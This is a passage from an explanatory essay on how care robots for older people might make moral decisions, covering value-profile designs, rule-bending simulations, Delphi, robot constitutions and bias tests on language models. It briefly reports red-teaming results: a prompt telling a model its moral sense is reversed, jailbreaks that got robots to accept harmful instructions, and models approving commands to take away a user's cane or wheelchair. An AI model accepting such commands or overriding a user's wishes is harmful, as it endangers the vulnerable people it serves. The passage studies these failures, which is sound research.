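| Accept the refusal | -2 | 2 | 0 |
| Remind her again | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Notify the nurse | 2 | -1 | -2 |

Accepting a refusal is better than notifying the nurse if 3*a* + 2*p* > 4*h*. The 82-year-old's answers show that *a* > *h* and 2*p* > *h*, so 3*a* + 2*p* > 3*h* + *h* = 4*h*. Accepting is also better than reminding her, which requires only 3*a* > 2*h*, so the robot accepts her refusal. Her neighbour's answers show that notifying is better than both accepting and reminding, so the robot tells the nurse. Two answers are enough to decide each case, although the robot does not know either woman's exact weights.

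It would have more trouble with a man who wants the robot to check on him but not to send his blood pressure to the clinic. Each row below gives weights that fit his answers, along with the total for each action.

| *h*, *a*, *p* | Accept | Remind | Notify | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.30, 0.34 | -0.12 | -0.30 | -0.26 | Accept |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | -0.60 | -0.20 | 0.20 | Notify |
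| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | -0.60 | -0.10 | -0.30 | Remind |

In the first two rows, health ranks above privacy and privacy above autonomy, yet the resulting actions differ. Knowing his ranking is therefore not enough, and the robot has to ask him more questions. Questions about refused tablets would probably be the most informative. But a profile is meant to guide the robot in situations nobody has asked about, so it would be of little use if the robot had to ask about every situation separately.

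Although the weights reflect the user's values, the designers still set the scores, including the two-point loss of privacy for notifying the nurse. Someone whose nurse is also her niece might consider that loss much greater. If she complained, a robot that adjusted only her weights would wrongly conclude that she values privacy more in general, and might then stop sending her blood pressure to the clinic as well.

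### What weights cannot represent

The 82-year-old might tell the robot to leave her alone if she knows what she is doing, however great the danger, but to ring the nurse, even over something small, if she is muddled. This sensible request resembles the pattern in the ethicists' verdicts that no set of weights could reproduce using the Andersons' original scores.

Pontier and Hoorn ran into the same problem. Their program gives autonomy a weight of 1, non-maleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52. They tested it on six refusals of treatment, including the four that the Andersons had used to train MedEthEx. The weights alone gave the ethicists' answer in five cases. They failed for the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds:

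- try again: -0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.74 + 1 × 0.52 = 0.76
- accept: 1 × 1 - 1 × 0.74 - 1 × 0.52 = -0.26

Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives two extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy, which raises the total for accepting to 1.74. This has the same effect as scoring a fully autonomous refusal as 3 instead of 1, so it also stretches the autonomy scale.

A robot that learns from its user would have to learn such exceptions as well as weights. It could ask her whether any danger would justify telling the nurse against her wishes. If she says no, the robot should treat her answer as a limit on what it may do, because a high enough score for health could still override a large weight for autonomy.

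### Who the design is for

Misselhorn intends her system for people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. They want to stay at home, and either cannot afford a human carer or do not want one there. The 82-year-old fits this description if she needs help to keep living alone. It excludes people with dementia and residents of care homes, where one robot might serve many people with different profiles.

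In 2019 Misselhorn wrote that nobody had yet put such an approach into practice. In her 2024 article she still presented it as a proposal and wrote that robot butlers for old people existed only as prototypes. Researchers have tested other hybrids in simulation, though, including one for elder care.

### A robot that may bend its rules

*Immune Moral Models?* (2021) draws on research into pro-social rule breaking, in which people break a rule to benefit others. In one of its examples, an elder-care robot may break a privacy rule if the person has not moved for ten minutes. If the robot repeatedly tries to override its rules, the rules may be incomplete.

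Ramanayake and Nallur simulated such a robot in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. A resident tells it not to follow her into the bathroom, where she usually spends ten minutes, give or take five. The robot can wait outside, go in or go to its charging station.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared three versions of the robot. The first always obeys its rules, including the resident's instruction. The second adds up scores for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. The third normally follows the rules but can make an exception after looking up the most similar cases in a store of expert opinions. It also has a setting from 1 to 10 for each value. They set wellbeing to 9 and each of the others to 3.

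The table gives the time from the start of each run, including her walk to the bathroom.

| What happens | Robot with fixed rules | Robot that adds up scores | Robot that can bend rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in after about 2¼ hours | Goes in after about 21 minutes |
| She is fine but takes 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in after about 21 minutes |

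The rule-bending robot did best when she never came out, but it also walked in on her when nothing was wrong. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that this violated her autonomy for no gain. The robot cannot see through the door, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

When the woman had a history of three emergencies, the robot went in ten minutes sooner, well before an ordinary toilet visit would end. With such a history, the robot might come in nearly every time she used the toilet. Some people would want this and others would hate it, but whoever sets up the robot chooses the settings for its values. Taking those settings from the woman's own profile would bring the design much closer to Misselhorn's.

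The simulation shows that a robot can combine written rules with knowledge of cases, but it does not show that the robot's judgment is good. It covered one dilemma in a simulated flat, and Ramanayake and Nallur consulted one experienced elder-care practitioner to validate the cases. The method could still help in the case of the declined tablet. A robot might have a rule never to report a refusal without the woman's consent, but make an exception on the morning her speech is slurred.

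### What other hybrids learn

Pontier and Hoorn designed their program to connect to Silicon Coppélia, a computer model of emotional decision-making that learns an individual patient's preferences from feedback, but they had not yet connected the two in 2012. In *A hybrid bottom-up and top-down approach to machine medical ethics*, a chapter in *Machine Medical Ethics*, van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015) describe a later experiment in which Silicon Coppélia ran on a hybrid ethic and matched medical professionals' actions in six clinical simulations. The top-down part of this ethic consists of moral theories about rules and duties, and the bottom-up part is reasoning from cases.

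In the 2012 version, Pontier and Hoorn chose the weights to fit a consensus in medical ethics, then added the rule about autonomy to fit one of the six cases. Matching all six therefore shows that their program can reproduce the ethicists' verdicts, but not that it can predict new ones.

A related program, described by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues in *Moral Coppélia*, divides autonomy into self-determination and meaningful choice. A woman who declines her medicine because she thinks it is a vitamin has self-determination, but her choice is not meaningful. A robot that gave autonomy a single score could not represent this difference.

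Other researchers have learned weights from the public. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people recruited online which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney. The most popular answers concerned age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and history of skin cancer.

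Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into a score for each type of patient. In the model they used, the probability that someone prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

where *p* is a patient's score. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a similar patient who had had skin cancer scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first patient about 81% of the time.

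The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses these scores only to choose among the solutions that achieve it. In five-year simulations, the old and new algorithms both matched about 62% of patients. But the new one matched the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type, a 70-year-old heavy drinker who had had skin cancer. Changing the sizes of the scores while keeping their order made little difference.

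Using learned weights only to break ties is a sensible precaution, and a care robot could do the same. Its designers could require it to call for help whenever its user is unresponsive, and let the user's weights decide only among the actions that rule allows. But the finding that only order matters does not carry over to value profiles. Freedman and colleagues kept the order of the patients, but changing the weights of a person's values can change which action comes out best even when the values stay in the same order, as it did for the man who declined his tablet.

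Averaging public opinion also suits decisions about who gets a kidney better than decisions about whether a patient takes her tablet. Giving a kidney to one patient means someone else goes without, so other people have a claim to be heard, whereas the tablet mainly affects the woman who takes it. Misselhorn objects that adding crowd-sourced opinion to expert judgment would only make paternalism "a matter of expert opinion plus majority view".

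*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* proposes a machine that contains several moral rules, including utilitarian, contractualist and duty-based ones, and treats them all as equally justified. Machine learning supplies the facts and estimates the rules use. A rule becomes active only when all the information it needs is available or easy to get and calculate.

This avoids having to decide which moral theory is right, but it makes the robot's decision depend on what information it happens to have. When the woman declines her anticoagulant, the robot can apply a rule about respecting competent refusals if it knows only that she is competent and has said no. A utilitarian rule also requires the probability of a stroke and a measure of how bad it would be. A robot without good medical estimates would therefore respect her refusal. If a software update gave it better estimates, the utilitarian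 rule would become active too and might favour notifying the nurse, even though nothing about the woman or her wishes had changed.

In the proposal, several rules can become active and conflict, though this is predicted to be uncommon. Nobody has tested that prediction on a machine.

| Hybrid | What people fix beforehand | What the machine learns | Who or what it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misselhorn | A list of values | How much each value matters | The person receiving care |
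| Ramanayake and Nallur | Rules and the settings for each value | When to bend a rule | Cases with expert opinions |
| Pontier and Hoorn | Duties, weights and a rule about autonomy | A patient's preferences, once connected to Silicon Coppélia | Feedback from the patient |
| Freedman and colleagues | The aim of making as many transplants as possible | Scores for breaking ties | Members of the public |
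| *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* | Several moral rules and a way to select them | Estimates that the rules need | Data about the situation |

Misselhorn's design is the only one of these in which the person receiving care sets the moral weights. This answers her complaint that the Andersons' programs apply the same rule to everyone, but it also means that any problem with the user's judgment carries over into the robot's decisions.

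### Preferences shaped by hardship

An old woman who feels useless may tell the robot not to bother anyone about her health. Nussbaum calls such preferences adaptive. Misselhorn uses the capabilities approach, in addition to interviews and focus groups, to correct for them, since health stays on the list of values however little a person expects.

These safeguards protect the list of shared values better than the weights each person gives them. The woman sets her weights by answering questions on a screen at home, with no focus group to ask why she thinks she is not worth a phone call. She can give health almost no weight, even though it is still on the list. Designers could set a minimum weight, but that would override the choices of people who have thought carefully about the risk and accept it.

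Misselhorn notes in a footnote that people might judge a scenario differently depending on whether it is about themselves or somebody else. A better safeguard may be for the robot to ask each question both ways. If the woman wants it to ring the nurse for another 82-year-old woman but not for herself, she may simply value her privacy more than most people. But if she explains that the other woman has grandchildren who need her, someone should talk to her before the robot relies on her answers.

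### When the person changes

A user who is competent when she gets the robot may later develop dementia. Misselhorn's design excludes people with dementia but includes no way to detect when a user develops it. The robot monitors itself for faults and can shut itself down if it becomes unsafe, but it does not check whether the user can still make the decisions it learns from.

This problem becomes more serious if the robot keeps adjusting her profile. If she starts refusing every tablet and shouting at the robot when it mentions the nurse, the robot will infer that she now cares more about autonomy and privacy. It will then report less, just as she becomes less able to look after herself. Freezing the profile would prevent this, but the robot would then keep acting on her old answers even if she has become frightened and now wants more company and more checks.

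In a chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics*, Johan Hoorn imagines a robot caring for a patient with advanced dementia and asks whether it should obey every command. According to van Rysewyk and Pontier, he offers a seven-step test of responsibility, for people or machines, that changes the priority of autonomy, avoiding harm, beneficence and justice. The steps range from merely doing something to having higher mental functions that are supposed to control the lower ones. Such a test would let the robot give autonomy less weight as a patient loses control, rather than no weight as soon as the patient is diagnosed.

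When the woman sets up the robot, it could also ask her who should review her profile if her answers become inconsistent, and which of her wishes should stand even if she later objects. This would not settle whether her earlier or later wishes should prevail, but the people deciding would at least know what she had wanted.

### The people who are left out

Misselhorn deliberately leaves relatives and carers out of the profile. She thinks people who need care should decide which values govern their own homes for as long as they are able to. She would not give a self-driving car its owner's value profile, because a car affects many other people.

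A care robot affects other people too, though usually less. If 40 patients on a nurse's list all have profiles like the neighbour's, the nurse may spend the morning answering calls about missed tablets. A daughter may have to give up her job after her parent has a stroke that a report could have prevented. The robot may also record visitors who never agreed to be recorded. In her 2024 article, Misselhorn accepts that a robot should ignore a user's preference for injuring or offending others, so she accepts limits on the profile.

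It makes sense to separate the weight the woman gives to shared values from other people's claims. The robot can use her profile to judge whether she wants the nurse to know about a missed dose, but it should not use the profile to decide how many calls the nurse has to take or whether it may film the daughter. Limits on calls and filming belong in the fixed part of the design, and the people they protect should have a say in writing them.

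### The robot as a moral avatar

In 2024 Misselhorn interpreted the design more ambitiously. Ideally, the robot would be its user's "moral avatar", a representation or extension of her moral character. It might then protect her autonomy better than a human carer or relative, who could be tempted to impose their own views.

Misselhorn has two replies to the objection that a person gives up part of her autonomy when she hands moral decisions to a machine. The avatar decides only when the user cannot decide on her own, and training it makes her exercise her moral judgment. Misselhorn therefore prefers a robot that asks explicit questions, though they are tedious, to one that infers the user's values by watching her, which might itself violate her privacy.

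This reply works well if the woman is lying unconscious on the floor, but less well when she declines her tablet. She is awake, so the robot can ask whether she wants the nurse to know. If it consults her profile instead, it uses her past answers to predict a decision she could make now. The profile is still useful for deciding whether to ask, since a person who hates interruptions may not want a discussion every morning. The profile also matters if she told the robot in the spring not to take no for an answer, but then the avatar represents what she wanted in the spring against what she wants now.

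Misselhorn insists that users must be able to override the robot at any time, because it can get their values wrong. An override is enough to stop an unwanted reminder, but it can't undo a report once a nurse has read it. Unless the case is urgent, the robot should therefore tell the user what it is about to send and give them time to cancel it.

Mark Coeckelbergh has questioned whether autonomy should guide care, because care always involves dependence and vulnerability. Misselhorn answers that it is patronising to tell people who want to run their own lives that they have misunderstood what matters. She is right that a care robot should not try to talk its user out of independence, but respecting a user's values does not always mean acting on her current ranking of them. A good nurse who knows the user well may ask whether she has thought about her daughter, and the user may change her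 mind, but an avatar built only to represent her would not be designed to raise the question.

Misselhorn has not withdrawn the idea, but she attaches conditions to it. Nobody should have to use such a robot, and it must not leave people isolated, since carers are often an old person's only company. She also questions the common claim that a shortage of carers makes automation necessary, and suggests letting more care workers migrate to the countries that need them. If the 82-year-old could choose between an avatar and a nurse with time to visit, designers would learn something from her choice that they could not learn from any profile of the robot's behaviour.

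## What changes when a language model runs the robot?

The programs described so far need somebody to turn a remark like "Oh, not that one today" into scores or conditions before they can decide anything. A language model can work from the remark itself. It also combines the bottom-up and top-down strategies, because developers train it on examples and then give it written principles.

### Where a language model gets its morals

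A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. To predict how an advice column or a quarrel in a novel will continue, it has to learn a lot about what people praise, forgive and resent. This step is bottom-up because nobody gives the model moral principles. But the writing includes cruelty as well as kindness, and a model at this stage can continue either.

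Developers then tune the model on feedback, usually by rewarding the kind of answer people prefer. Tennant and colleagues class this as fully bottom-up too, because nobody has to state the principle behind a choice. They add that tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around what the model learned earlier.

Developers can introduce written principles during training. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers using a list of principles, its constitution. The results then replace people's choices in training. The method is a hybrid because people write the principles, which is top-down, and the model learns from examples how to follow them, which is bottom-up.

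Developers can also put the principles in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Tennant and colleagues count this as top-down and point out that it assumes the model can reason from a general principle to a particular case.

### "Do no harm" in plain English

According to Sermanet and colleagues, roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were "in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model removes this obstacle. It can work without a definition of harm because it has learned how people use the word from countless sentences, which treat an operation differently from a stabbing. A robot that must prevent harm to a patient will therefore normally let a surgeon operate, even if nobody has written an exception for surgery.

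The disadvantage is that nobody can look up what the model takes "harm" to mean. Formal verification can prove that a program obeys a rule whose terms have fixed definitions, but it can't prove that a model will understand a word as its designers do. Two models may also apply the same rule differently. Sermanet and colleagues asked two models whether various actions were undesirable in situations based on hospital injury reports. Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%. Adding Asimov's three laws lowered Gemini's agreement to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's to 92.0%. The laws did not work as a fixed standard, although the test had only 163 human labels, so chance could explain gaps this small.

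Learned interpretation also goes wrong in ways people find odd. The same team had a model judge instructions against a constitution using live video. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and forbade cutting a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. Another time it forbade cutting the banana, which it classed as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. The researchers decline to call the egg verdict a mistake, because some people think it is wrong to use animals for food.

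### Delphi

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a language model can learn from people's moral judgments. The researchers took a model that already did well on common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. The resulting model, Delphi, classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

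The idea comes from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could collect many people's verdicts on cases and look for the patterns behind them. Jiang and colleagues say they start this way because abstract rules are brittle when applied to real situations, and because a large collection of other people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on other judgments from the same collection. But even when trained on only a thousandth of the examples, it reached 86.9%. Fewer than 2,000 judgments could hardly teach a program about subjects as varied as bears, libraries and funerals, so Delphi must have learned most of what it needed in its earlier training.

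To test Delphi for prejudice, the researchers gave it 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", pairing 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the difference may be due to ambiguity, since "have the right" can describe how the world is, and in many places poor people's rights are not upheld in practice. But a model that learns morality from descriptions of behaviour has to distinguish what people do from what they ought to do, and Delphi sometimes failed to.

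Delphi's judgments were also culturally narrow. Most of the people who supplied its training judgments were educated white Americans, and it wrongly labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that machine morality needs both bottom-up learning from examples, to capture the details of situations, and top-down principles, to correct shared prejudices. Rawls argued similarly in 1971 that ethics should work "from both ends", with principles and judgments about cases each correcting the other.

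Delphi's developers tried this in two ways. First, they selected questions that people had asked on Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had people correct the answers. Training on these corrections reduced the share of rights that Delphi rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. The principle guided only the choice of examples, so the method is still mostly bottom-up.

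The second version, Delphi-Hybrid, uses explicit rules. It rewords a situation, breaks it into parts and asks Delphi to judge each one. It then adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Finally, it searches for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, while the hybrid rejected it. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on extreme questions like this, but 2.0% less accurate on everyday situations. This trade-off might not suit a care robot, which deals almost entirely with everyday situations. However, people can inspect the hybrid's contradictions and change its rules.

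### How much to write down

Companies that build language models face the same choice between rules and judgment. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and relies on the model's judgment to apply them. It absolutely prohibits a few extremely dangerous actions, such as helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's firmest rules come first, then the instructions of the company that builds a product on the model, and then the user's.

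In a home, that order would put the woman below the company that supplies her robot. If the company told the robot to report every missed dose, her objection alone would not cancel that instruction. Misselhorn's design gives the person receiving care the final say on such matters, so a developer following it would have to write that rule into the company's instructions.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write a constitution for robots. They start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. The model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and another program edits the picture. The model then generates instructions that a robot might receive in that scene and writes rules to stop it from following the bad ones. One rule is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

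The model can also amend a rule by generating a case in which the rule gives the wrong result. For example, Asimov's first law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. Townsend and colleagues refine a rule about curtains in a similar way, but they rely on carers and lawyers. Here the model does that work, and people review the result at the end.

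Sermanet and colleagues call their approach bottom-up because it derives rules from situations. But once the rules are in the prompt, the robot applies written principles to cases, as in a top-down design. GenEth, the Andersons' program, also moves from bottom-up to top-down when it learns a principle from verdicts.

To find out how much the wording matters, the team compared hundreds of constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of safety questions. They asked each question normally, and again after telling the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people.

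| Constitution | Normal | Sense of good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Briefly telling the model to do what a good person would do gave the best result in the table under normal conditions, because the model had already learned roughly what good people do. This instruction failed much more often when what the model had learned was unreliable. A specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, keeps working because the robot can apply it without judging what is good.

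More detailed constitutions are harder to check, though. The longest one in the table is about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and no care home manager will check it line by line. The 32 rules are about 24 times shorter and did nearly as well.

Rules drawn from one kind of example may also help with another, though the evidence is modest. The team generated its constitutions from pictures, but one of them raised Gemini's agreement on the written injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%.

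None of this ranks the rules. One generated constitution requires the robot to "respect the privacy and property of others", to obtain consent before acting, and to communicate concerns "to the appropriate personnel". When the woman declines her anticoagulant and wants nobody told, the last rule is a reason to call the nurse, and the other two are reasons to stay silent. The model will choose without instructions from its designers on how to resolve the conflict.

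### From words to movement

When a language model runs a robot, a separate system usually moves the robot's arm. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a language model that acts as a "high-level brain". It takes in speech and continuous video, plans the steps of a task, and hands each step to a second model that controls the motors. It can also call any function that a developer provides. In a care robot, one function could be "notify the nurse", and the moral decision would be whether to call it.

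*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier generation, describes several layers of protection. The model has to speak respectfully and reason about safety before it acts, while separate systems prevent collisions. Those systems, the lowest layer, work like the safety equipment on any machine. They prevent only physical accidents and would not stop a robot from politely telling the wrong person about a woman's medicines.

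A robot also needs to recognise danger when nobody describes it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests models on scenarios based on real injuries. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge how severe it could be, and say whether alerting the grandmother would reduce the risk.

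GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of risk in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would affect the risk was 74%. On video, accuracy in recognising risks was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, but Gemini's fell much less. Smaller models, which robots may need because they respond faster, generally did worse.

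The models had even more trouble with a robot's own limits. Jindal and colleagues told them, for instance, that the robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that it could safely pick up. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the constraint. Extra time to reason helped every model, and the models the team trained to reason about such limits did best.

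Those results date from September 2025, and models have improved since. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 reliably follows more safety instructions than its predecessor, and that it stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) adds a test of whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when it is unsure. A care robot must do something similar when it can't tell whether a person has made a decision or is confused.

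Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's uses and limits, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example. Reminding someone to take a tablet that prevents strokes could well count as such work.

Written tests also miss what happens after a robot acts. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, points out that a single action can immediately change the risks around a robot. It adds that resetting a simulation after a failure does not show that a robot could recover from one. A robot that upsets the woman at breakfast has to keep working with her afterwards.

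### Disabled and older people

A care robot needs information about its user, such as their age and whether they use a wheelchair. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested how such information affects language models' output. They prompted GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with descriptions of people and questions about how a robot should treat them.

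When asked which facial expression the robot should show, GPT-3.5 chose sadness for people who were blind, mute, paralysed or had lost a limb, and happiness or surprise for nearly everyone else. Mistral chose sadness for anyone described as "old" or "elderly". A robot that followed this advice would look sorry for the woman every time she came into the kitchen. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which disabled people describe such pity as harmful.

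Another test made the model choose which of two people a robot should ask to do a job. For carrying a heavy box, GPT-3.5's probability of choosing the non-disabled person was on average 0.98 higher than its probability of choosing the disabled one. A gap of 1 would mean it always chose the non-disabled person. The gap appeared whatever the disability was, including those that don't affect lifting. For cooking dinner, the gap was 0.67. Mistral favored the disabled person, by 0.33 for the box and 0.35 for dinner. Since the two models disagreed about the same people, neither can have been choosing simply by what disabled people are able to do.

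The researchers also tested whether models would approve harmful commands. Lindahl (2025) reports for Carnegie Mellon University that every model approved at least one command that could seriously hurt someone. According to IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots*, the models overwhelmingly approved commands to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. People who rely on these aids compared this to having a leg broken.

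GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are several generations old, and a current model may well refuse to take anyone's cane, but the testing method is still useful. A care organisation could describe the same refusal by a blind woman, a deaf man and a person with no stated disability, and check whether the robot treats them differently without a good reason.

### ElliQ

ElliQ, a lamp-like companion for older people who live alone, already runs on language models in people's homes. New York State began a pilot in 2022 and Washington State began one in 2024. Washington's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, started paying for ElliQ in 2026. In *Building a companion*, Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) analyse the code of ethics that Intuition Robotics, the company that makes ElliQ, wrote for it. The company's chief executive and its product lead are two of the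 paper's seven authors.

The code has six principles. ElliQ must not pretend to be human or use the relationship to sell things. It should encourage contact with other people and limit how often it starts a conversation. It may share data only with "explicit and specific permission", and it should not discuss someone's medicines in front of guests. Some limits are fixed, so ElliQ cannot access a user's bank details even if the user asks it to. Others depend on interpretation, because ElliQ has to work out from a conversation whether a topic is sensitive and who is listening.

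The company also has rules about whose goals ElliQ pursues. If a daughter suggests that her mother should walk more, ElliQ raises the idea with the mother and encourages it only if she agrees. But if the mother has connected ElliQ to her doctor or nurse, that clinician sets the medication instructions.

Suppose the 82-year-old has an ElliQ and declines to take her tablet. The code clearly requires ElliQ to get her permission before notifying the nurse. It is less clear about reminders. The introduction says that the user's wishes guide every decision, but the second principle says that ElliQ should always act in her best interest and let her wishes govern its recommendations "when possible". None of the six principles mentions refused medicine, so the designers or the language model must determine how often ElliQ asks again.

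Berlinger and colleagues examine the company's documents rather than ElliQ's conduct. Their paper is good evidence of what the makers intend, but somebody would have to observe many conversations to learn how often ElliQ behaves as they intend.

### A tablet and a reason

A language model is most useful when the woman gives a reason. Suppose she says, "Not that one, it had me up half the night, and my sister's in the spare room." A robot with fixed rules would record a refusal and remind her in half an hour. A language model can infer that she means the water tablet, that she took the last one too late in the day, and that she is worried about waking her sister. The robot could then offer to ask the nurse about a better time to take it.

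A language model can also handle cases that nobody wrote down. When the daughter's car won't start, the model can work out that the nurse's permission to skip the tablet depended on the outing. If the woman offers her anticoagulant to her sister, the model doesn't need a rule about sisters, because its training text contains many warnings against sharing prescriptions. Designers therefore have much less trouble with facts that unexpectedly turn out to matter. But Jindal and colleagues found that the models were much better at recognising a danger than at judging whether an action would reduce it, which is a reason for some caution.

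Consistency is less certain with a language model, because small changes of wording can alter its answer. In Azeem and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 treated "Romani" people differently from "Gypsy" people. The first public version of Delphi had a similar weakness. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it approved of spending $15,000 on Christmas presents for one's children and also of spending $15 million. A care robot should respond the same way to a woman who says "no thanks" on Monday and "not today" on Tuesday if nothing else has changed.

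A robot that makes decisions every day will make many errors even if its average accuracy is high. The highest agreement on the written injury questions was 94.7%. If a robot judged refusals equally well and the person it cared for declined one tablet a day, the robot would depart from most people's judgment about 19 times a year. Some of those departures would be harmless, such as an extra reminder, but others could be reports the person never agreed to.

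Language models can also give way under pressure. Models that learn from approval tend to flatter, and people can argue a model out of its rules. Sermanet and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got every robot they tried to accept harmful instructions. When a second model checked each command against some of the generated constitutions, it caught all the bad commands, but the test covered only seven driving situations.

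In a home, the pressure is more likely to come from a daughter who wants her mother to take a tablet and says to the robot, "Just tell her it's a vitamin." The robot should refuse, however often the daughter asks. But if the mother keeps saying she doesn't want the tablet, that is a reason to stop asking her, because the decision is hers. Training the robot to be firm in general would not be enough, because whether it should yield depends on who is insisting and about what.

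A language model's explanations are the hardest part to check. The model can give a reason for its decision, name the rule it followed and suggest an alternative, all in words the woman understands, which is a great improvement on "this action had the highest estimate". But Jeremy's calculation caused its verdict, whereas a language model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by choosing plausible words, so the reason it gives may not be the real one. For example, a robot might call the nurse because its instructions describe the woman as "elderly", and then give her blood pressure as the reason.

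Designers can test for this by changing one fact at a time. They could rerun the conversation once without the word "elderly" and once with a normal blood pressure reading. If the robot stops calling the nurse when the word is removed but still calls when the reading is normal, her blood pressure was not the reason.

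## Should a care robot make moral decisions at all?

Designers who use either strategy assume that a care robot should weigh moral considerations itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build a robot whose moral reasoning goes beyond safety and doesn't rely on a person's input at the time. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have this ability.

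Eight researchers and commentators replied, mostly separately, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Some of them agree with the critics on particular points.

### The usual reasons for moral machines

Some people say that machines that make moral decisions are inevitable, because hospitals and homes are starting to use robots, which can hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home has to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the human operator, who makes the decision.

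Fabio Fossa, one of the eight, replies that Corti has no moral role because it does only part of the emergency operator's job. If a company automated the whole emergency line, the machine would take over the operator's moral role too. Similarly, a pill dispenser that beeps leaves the moral decisions to people, but a robot that replaces a visiting carer also has to respond when someone refuses a tablet.

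Another reason is to prevent harm. The critics point out that engineers already do this by making machines safe or limiting where people use them. The guard over a lawnmower's blades and the sensor in a lift door both prevent injuries without any moral reasoning. The critics would call a robot designed this way "safe" rather than "moral", because the word "moral" encourages users to believe that the machine cares about them.

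Fossa imagines a very weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. A robot that goes on feeding her without injuring her is safe, but arguably wrongs her. Formosa and Ryan similarly argue in *Making Moral Machines* that a robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take her medication every time, whatever she wants. These examples show that good care requires more than safety, but not that the robot has to reason about ethics, since a designer could forbid it to feed or medicate anyone who says no.

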